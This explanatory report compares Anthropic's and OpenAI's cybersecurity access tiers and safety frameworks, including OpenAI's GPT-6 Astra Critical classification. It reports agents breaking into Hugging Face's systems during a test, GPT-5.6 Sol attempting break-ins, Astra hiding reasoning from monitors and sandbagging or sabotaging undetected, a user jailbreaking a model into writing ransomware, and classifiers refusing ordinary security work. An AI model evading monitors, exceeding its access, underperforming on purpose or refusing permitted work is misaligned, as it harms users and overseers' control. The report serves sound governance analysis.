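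Anthropic requires more evidence for higher levels of access. Individuals who want Defense Access show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their security work. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

For Red Team Access, an organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks and that its testers work on devices it controls. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and supply a client reference or a redacted example of its work. An in-house team must show that its company has a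 serious security programme, for instance through an audit certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for a year.

These checks establish that an applicant is a real security team, but they cannot guarantee how each member will use the model. The user limits reduce the risk of misuse by keeping the group small. At the two higher levels, an organisation may add only people from the team it named in its application, and its administrators count towards the total. If it exceeds the limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes enough people.

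Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse. Security teams could find this difficult to accept, because their conversations with the model may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

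Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test systems such as power grids, and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough, because most operators need to defend their systems and can do that with Defense Access. US officials help to review every application at this level, but Anthropic's terms do not specify whether they can veto an applicant. Anthropic moved members of Project Glasswing to Specialized Access without a new approval for the current models.

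### What changed tier between July and October

The October terms do not correspond exactly to the July categories. Anthropic wrote the July list for Fable 5, the single-level programme covered Opus and Sonnet, and the new levels apply to later models. Differences between the texts may therefore reflect a stronger model as well as policy changes. Even so, several kinds of work now have different conditions.

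On paper, reverse-engineering malware and responding to break-ins have moved from the allowed tier towards the restricted one. In July Anthropic counted both as benign. In October it warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advised professionals whose work they blocked to apply for verification. Both activities are now among the work permitted under Defense Access. However, Anthropic may only have been acknowledging that its safety margin already affected these requests.

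Anthropic also changed its description of what people can do without verification. In early October, its examples included finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code. The current version lists reviewing code, patching known problems and sorting through security alerts, but not finding new flaws. Anthropic may have just shortened the text, since reviewing code often means looking for flaws. A small software firm that relies on Fable for this work would still have reason to ask whether it now needs verification.

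Penetration testing remained in the restricted tier, but the conditions became stricter for people who work alone. Approval under the single-level programme covered both basic penetration testing and bug bounties. A bug bounty hunter who applies as an individual today can get only Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real but not developing an exploit for it. These two activities are hard to separate because people usually prove a flaw is real by exploiting it. Existing members kept their access to the models they were already using.

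In July, tests of power stations and interbank payment systems were in the same category as ordinary penetration testing. Tests of these systems now require Specialized Access, so Anthropic has in effect split its high-risk category in two.

The list of bans changed most. In July Anthropic mainly prohibited techniques, such as building malware, evading antivirus software and controlling hijacked computers through hidden channels. At every October access level, it prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service with traffic to knock it offline), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Most of these are outcomes or aims. A verified red team that imitates a real attacker has to use many of the July techniques, so banning them would defeat the purpose of giving it access.

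Some work that Anthropic prohibited for Fable 5 has therefore probably moved to the restricted tier for verified teams. Building attack tools, which Red Team Access permits, is hard to separate from developing malware, which the July list prohibits. Anthropic introduces the October bans with the word "including", so the list is not exhaustive, and the company's general Usage Policy still applies in full. A red team cannot conclude that it may write a self-spreading worm for an authorised exercise just because the list does not mention worms.

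### Complaints from people who were blocked

Security workers complained that the classifiers stopped ordinary work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), a red-team worker describes asking Claude in April to look for interesting patterns in the settings of Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Claude refused and pointed to the verification programme. The Resilient Cyber article describes how its author was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when a classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own categories treat reading about security as benign, so this was almost certainly a false positive.

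Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad, and presents the complaints as a sign that the safeguards are strong. The complaints are weak evidence of this, because a classifier can block many harmless requests and still miss harmful ones. Better evidence comes from testing before launch, when Anthropic's teams, outside organisations and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

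Verification was supposed to help legitimate users, and Helton was approved within days. Helton then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware, which approval was never supposed to allow, and concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". This was one user's experience in the programme's first weeks, so it cannot show how often the safeguards failed, but it points to two separate problems. Anthropic may approve the wrong person, and a model may do prohibited work for someone Anthropic was right to approve. The additional evidence Anthropic now requires from red teams addresses only the first problem.

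Helton compares the programme with the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who holds an account, watch for unusual activity and check risky customers more closely. American law makes banks liable if they ignore criminal use of their accounts. Helton could not tell whether Anthropic was acting out of concern for safety or preparing for similar liability.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

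A broader complaint is that AI companies now decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI runs a similar selective-access programme. Axios adds that selective access helps the AI companies commercially, because they can sell a powerful model while keeping it away from attackers.

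The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic does more than check credentials. It may turn down an organisation because of the laws where it operates, or because someone could force it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic is therefore judging governments as well as companies, and an applicant can do little to change its country's laws.

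Anthropic's main answer is that the restrictions are temporary and that it is loosening them as its safeguards improve. When Fable 5 launched, Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and might divert some legitimate security work to a weaker model. In August Anthropic promised to extend Mythos to as many defenders as it safely could. It offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain with little money. It also let business customers run Mythos scans of their own code without direct access to the model. The project had begun with a small group of selected organisations, but the October programme opened Mythos to individuals who pass the checks for Defense Access.

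Wider access addresses the criticism that Mythos is only for large companies, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. In July it acknowledged that it would sometimes reject eligible people by mistake, and invited those people to appeal to the company. Under the current terms, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Anthropic has also called for regulation that would apply the same rules to every leading developer and give defenders more certainty about their access to powerful models. For now, a security team that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

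## OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds and the GPT-6 Astra decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts whole models by the most dangerous things they can do, whereas Anthropic's cybersecurity catalogue sorts requests and the people who make them. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The rewritten version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was still current in September 2026, when OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the highest level.

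### Five tests for tracking a capability

The framework covers only abilities that could cause "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI makes an ability a "tracked category", and measures it before each major release, if the risk passes five tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the ability to the harm.
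- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale in the definition.
- Net new: people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with older tools. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

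OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It lists five more as "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track. These include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The weapons category is on this list partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot study it fully outside government.

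OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools of 2021, so the model can reach the threshold even if five rival models already give the same help. In Anthropic's catalogue, by contrast, finding a flaw becomes low-risk once other companies' models can find it too. OpenAI's fixed baseline keeps the threshold stable, but over time the classification becomes a poorer measure of how much danger one more model adds.

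### What High and Critical mean

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model at High significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. A model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". For cybersecurity, OpenAI defines them as follows:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **What the model can do** | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | With tools but no human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working zero-day exploits for them; or, given only a broad goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish |
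| **What OpenAI must do** | Secure the model against theft, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system is one that its owners have made difficult to attack.

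OpenAI describes possible safeguards for the High threshold. An appendix lists security controls such as strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. To guard against misuse, OpenAI can rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, on monitoring to detect misuse in time, or on limiting access to trusted users. Verified access is therefore one of the framework's own safeguards, so OpenAI can offer it without an exception.

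OpenAI had written no such list for Critical. It gave the same instruction to halt in all three tracked categories, and added that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

To classify a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with threshold scores set in advance, and orders slower expert studies when it needs more evidence. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may later reveal more capability. The final classification is a judgment based on all the evidence, so passing a particular score does not automatically make a model Critical.

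### Who recommends, decides and oversees

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

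A release under the framework therefore belongs in the escalation-required tier, although every authority is inside OpenAI. The advisory group is not very independent, because the company's leadership appoints its members and chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Of the bodies in this chain, only the board can stop the chief executive.

### From four levels to two

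OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

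In 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its work. It also stopped rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called "flawed". Instead, the advisory group examines each safeguard and judges whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This makes some sense because a model can refuse everything in a standard test and still be vulnerable to a clever jailbreak. But outsiders cannot check this judgment as they could have checked the earlier limit.

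*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, calls the High standard "super vague" and objects that its requirement, to sufficiently minimise the risk, would be right at any level of danger. It welcomes the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the 2023 version covered in a single sentence. It also says the new version has too little accountability. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results, whereas the 2025 version provides for outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

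OpenAI also changed the definition of Critical for cybersecurity, but did not list this among its key changes. The 2023 version required a model to produce zero-day exploits "across all software projects", so a model that could break into most of the world's software would not have met that standard. The 2025 version changed the wording to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which made Critical easier to reach. Under both versions, a model can also reach Critical through new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

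### Why persuasion left the framework

The largest category OpenAI removed was persuasion. In the 2023 version, a model reached the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI described such a model as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to the Model Spec, the ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The company argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria and that many of the problems need solutions across society. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change under a headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

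In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society must deal with part of the persuasion problem but denies that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". He gave the company's reasoning to o3, one of OpenAI's own models. The response called the reasoning "strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a research category.

OpenAI's case is reasonable for ordinary propaganda, which is hard to measure and whose effects build up slowly. It is much weaker for the extreme ability described in 2023, since a weapon for controlling countries would surely count as severe. The replacement rules, such as the ban on campaigning, limit what customers may do with a model, but the current framework doesn't require OpenAI to delay a release or stop training, however persuasive the model is.

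OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it wrote to comply with rules in California and the European Union, includes harmful manipulation among its risks. The framework sets three levels for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to watch for misuse after release.

### The marginal-risk clause

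The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor. Suppose another company releases a model with few safeguards that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Attackers can then use that model, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model prevent less harm. The marginal risk of OpenAI's model is the danger it adds to what is already available.

OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. It must also share information to support the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

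Without the clause, a fixed baseline might lead OpenAI to block useful work to prevent harm that anyone could cause with another model. But the clause could also contribute to a race to the bottom, which OpenAI says it wants to avoid. If several companies adopted the same rule, each could loosen its safeguards in turn while remaining slightly stricter than the least strict company. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

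Other companies' models can influence a decision even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, because the advisory group considers them when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. When OpenAI announced the Astra release, it argued that Astra's own safeguards were strong enough and did not rely on the clause.

### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at that level until the company tested Astra.

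OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company had decided the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Its 2023 framework had described a hypothetical case in which OpenAI forecast a critical cyber model six months ahead, before training had finished. With Astra, OpenAI instead had to strengthen its controls around a model it was already using.

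Before it was certain, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework used the word "halt".

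OpenAI had already interrupted some training for another reason. During an internal cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had switched off its usual production safeguards for the test, and later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, and some Astra training already met the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

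OpenAI also admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, automated detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

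In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this as a rewrite.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

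### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence behind the classification. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. That result alone is weak evidence about whether Astra meets the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI also worried about contamination, since some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data.

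The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. Developers had disclosed these flaws between June and August 2026, so Astra was less likely to have learned about them in training. Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and generated much less text. It also found two zero-day flaws during the test and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting both to the software's maintainers.

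Expert-led tests came closest to the wording of the threshold. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain harmful code, and ran commands on the computer itself. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

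These are strong results, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in general use. However, OpenAI described attacks on a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, which may not amount to the "many" critical systems in the definition. This doubt made little practical difference, because OpenAI had been prepared to act when it could not rule out Critical. The main risk of choosing Critical was wasted time and money, whereas a dangerous model could have ended up under weaker controls if OpenAI had chosen High.

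### What the safeguards achieved

For a model at this level, OpenAI wanted protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The improvement is large, but about one jailbreak in twelve still worked. A patient attacker can try many times, so refusals at this rate cannot protect a Critical model on their own. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to set a target for how well each safeguard must work, but it published the 91.5% refusal rate without giving the target.

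OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that AI attackers had written to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI expected those models to do badly on it. If OpenAI built the 91.5% test in the same way, the gap between Astra and the older model exaggerates Astra's advantage. Half the prompts in the system card's set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

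OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave unprompted. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks from ExploitGym and left tempting ways to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

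OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had spent heavily on monitoring in August, and Astra was the model that most needed it. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall, and it regards training the model to behave well as the main protection, with monitoring as a further layer.

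At release, most users received a version that refuses advanced security work. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the refused work includes writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the limits also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to repair their systems. The safeguards may interrupt long tasks unrelated to security, and users of some products may have to review a paused action. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the same abilities would help defenders but, without appropriate safeguards, could make attackers more effective.

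### Did the release follow the 2025 text?

Under the framework's general rule, a Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, both during development and before release. OpenAI makes this judgment itself, and it concluded that Astra's safeguards met the test for release. In its announcements of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI did not disclose what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended.

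The instruction to halt development is more specific, and it is doubtful that OpenAI complied with it. The company paused a good deal of work but never completely stopped developing Astra. In 2023 it had explicitly exempted development that improves safety, and had allowed other work to resume once it was reasonably sure that resuming was safe. The 2025 instruction contains neither provision.

OpenAI would not have a strong defence in arguing that the rule did not apply until 1 September, when it confirmed the classification. The framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, and by 1 September the large training run had been under way again for four days.

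A better defence is that the August requirements were the missing standard, although OpenAI presented them as measures for Astra and similar work. OpenAI had specified isolated environments, network controls, encryption and constant monitoring, and let work resume only when it complied. On this reading, the halt applied to each task until it met the standard, which is sensible because safety researchers also need to use the model. A general list of controls and possible ways to test the safeguards is public for High, but OpenAI's announcements about Astra gave no equivalent list for Critical.

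OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it did not. On 28 September, almost four weeks after the classification, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered initial guidelines and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The paper, published a month after OpenAI restarted its own large run, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

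OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom has no revised Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the protections OpenAI uses in practice at each stage of development, from research through internal use to public release. OpenAI therefore appears to have released its first Critical model without publishing the standard that its rule called for, and not to have published it for at least two months afterwards.

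On a plain reading, OpenAI did not follow the rule. It did act on the classification, though, and says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI argues that the risks now extend across the whole of training and need a broader approach than the 2025 framework. That is a good reason to revise the framework, but it does not explain why OpenAI could not revise it before the release. The episode also supports ailabwatch's complaint about vagueness, since OpenAI could judge for itself that it had met the "sufficiently minimize" standard without meeting the more exact commitment.

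California's AI law probably adds little pressure on OpenAI to halt development at Critical. OpenAI's official safety document under that law is its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework. The top cyber level in the Frontier Governance Framework repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word but includes no instruction to halt. OpenAI may continue developing a model at that level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

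### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

The Critical label determined how OpenAI had to protect Astra, but the company still needed a way to choose who could use the model's strongest cyber abilities. TechInformed reported an early plan to offer vetted cyber defence customers tiered access to "enhanced capabilities". OpenAI also planned a council of experienced defenders to advise on the boundary between useful abilities and misuse.

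The plan became a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. That same week, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies. By May, OpenAI offered the three levels of access compared in its React demonstration, with GPT-5.5-Cyber at the highest level.

In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable, with deeper analysis of large bodies of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Both changes meant that a user wrongly approved during vetting could do more harm.

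Trusted Access for Cyber has since become Daybreak, which has a Blue and a Red level. In security, blue teams are the defenders whom red teams test. OpenAI planned to extend access to Astra's advanced functions beyond the first testers to Daybreak Blue, to support defensive use.

Daybreak Blue access is meant for defensive work, but it allows Astra to write working exploits. OpenAI tested this on the V8 flaws and published the scores. Anthropic's Defense Access does not cover exploit development. OpenAI has a practical reason to include it, since defenders often need an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous or that a repair works. But including it also makes the identity checks more important, because a criminal who obtained Blue access would have much of what an attacker needs.

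On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it presented as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents". The 2025 rule on Critical development applies regardless of release plans, so if the new model matches Astra's abilities, the rule covers it too, however carefully OpenAI chooses its users.

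## Anthropic's safety levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also classify whole models by what they can do. In September 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Laboratories handle harmless microbes at biosafety level 1 and the Ebola virus at level 4, under far stricter containment. AI Safety Levels likewise require stricter precautions for models with more dangerous abilities.

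### How a threshold triggers a level

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on catastrophic risks. At first, Anthropic used "AI Safety Level" for both a model and the precautions around it. Since October 2024, the term has referred only to the precautions. Under the 2024 policy, a model that reached a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the matching level. Each level had a deployment standard, to prevent misuse by users, and a security standard, to prevent theft of the model's weights.

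The 2024 revision also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance as it had before. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious.

### The activation of level 3 for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. A model reached the relevant threshold if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

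Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the level 3 threshold for level 2 safeguards to be adequate. But that model had improved on tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon. After its launch, Anthropic decided to apply level 3 safeguards to its next top model even if it had not established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before they became compulsory and expected to need practice to get them right.

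Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring a virus, behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and was better at using tools and completing multi-step tasks. Some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested at the same time, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

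The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' safety tests, describes the level 3 tests for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. These tests measured whether the model could help people with little expertise through the main steps of a biological attack. Some were long virology tasks Anthropic developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The institute found no tests for chemical risk, although the threshold covered chemical weapons.

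None of this proved that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model, and said it might return to level 2 if the stronger safeguards proved unnecessary. It applied them because its policy required a case that the model was safely below the threshold, and it could no longer make that case. Anthropic also found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine the model's status. Waiting for certainty would have meant delaying the release or relying on weaker safeguards in the meantime. Anthropic did rule out the need for level 4.

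### What level 3 added

The main addition was a set of real-time safety classifiers. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses into three categories (prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but related to the threat) and generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

Anthropic accepted that its classifiers might let through some dangerous facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. It expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which would keep working from one question to the next. It also set up slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers missed, offered up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and paid outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks. To protect the model weights, it limited how fast data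 could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions.

Some researchers need the material that the classifiers block. Anthropic vets their organisations by hand, checking that each is legitimate, protects its systems and has followed the usage policy. It exempts approved users from some of the blocks but keeps monitoring them, and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. The exempted material is therefore in the restricted tier.

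The best evidence that the classifiers work comes from earlier versions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. On seven of the questions, the jailbroken answers scored lower for detail than answers from a model without safeguards, but participants could move on as soon as they reached a pass mark, which probably lowered their scores. The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller than the tested versions, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat.

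The deployment standard required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. On 14 May it had also narrowed the security standard, so that safeguards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using a jailbreak, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, which gives outsiders reason to doubt the standard.

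### The policy now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic now uses safety levels only to describe the safeguards on its existing models. It found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid", so the policy instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make to show that the risk is under control.

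Anthropic has also changed most of the thresholds since the spring of 2025:

| | Spring 2025 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons made by amateurs** | Significant help in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Significant help in making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic |
| **Weapons made by stronger groups** | Substantial help for the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Replacing the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon |
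| **AI research** | Separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for dramatically speeding up progress | One threshold, for replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost or for doubling the pace of progress |

The thresholds no longer include radiological and nuclear weapons. Read literally, the 2025 wording covered help with any single step, while the current wording requires help with both getting a weapon and deploying it. Anthropic had already described the threshold as requiring both when it released Opus 4. The current policy also has a threshold for AI systems with enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

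The most important change came in version 3.0, in February 2026, which separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It had previously committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It still plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as level 3 for weapons made by amateurs. For novel weapons, it plans to apply safeguards of at least that strength to a wider range of uses.

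Anthropic presents this as a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on leading models. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold if the company has a clear lead and cannot show that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

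Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the extra transparency but notes that it still depends largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it would rather companies be honest about their constraints than make promises they will not keep. OpenAI's failure to follow its own instruction to halt development of Astra supports that view. Even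 so, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise before any competitor had forced it to. For the most dangerous future models, its thresholds now mainly require it to explain its decision, whereas they previously required it to have safeguards in place first.

### Has Anthropic crossed its AI research threshold?

The threshold for AI research has been the hardest to define, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026. Doubling the pace of progress means achieving two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better methods normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily meet the threshold. The July wording also excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, because Anthropic wants to detect progress that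 is likely to keep accelerating.

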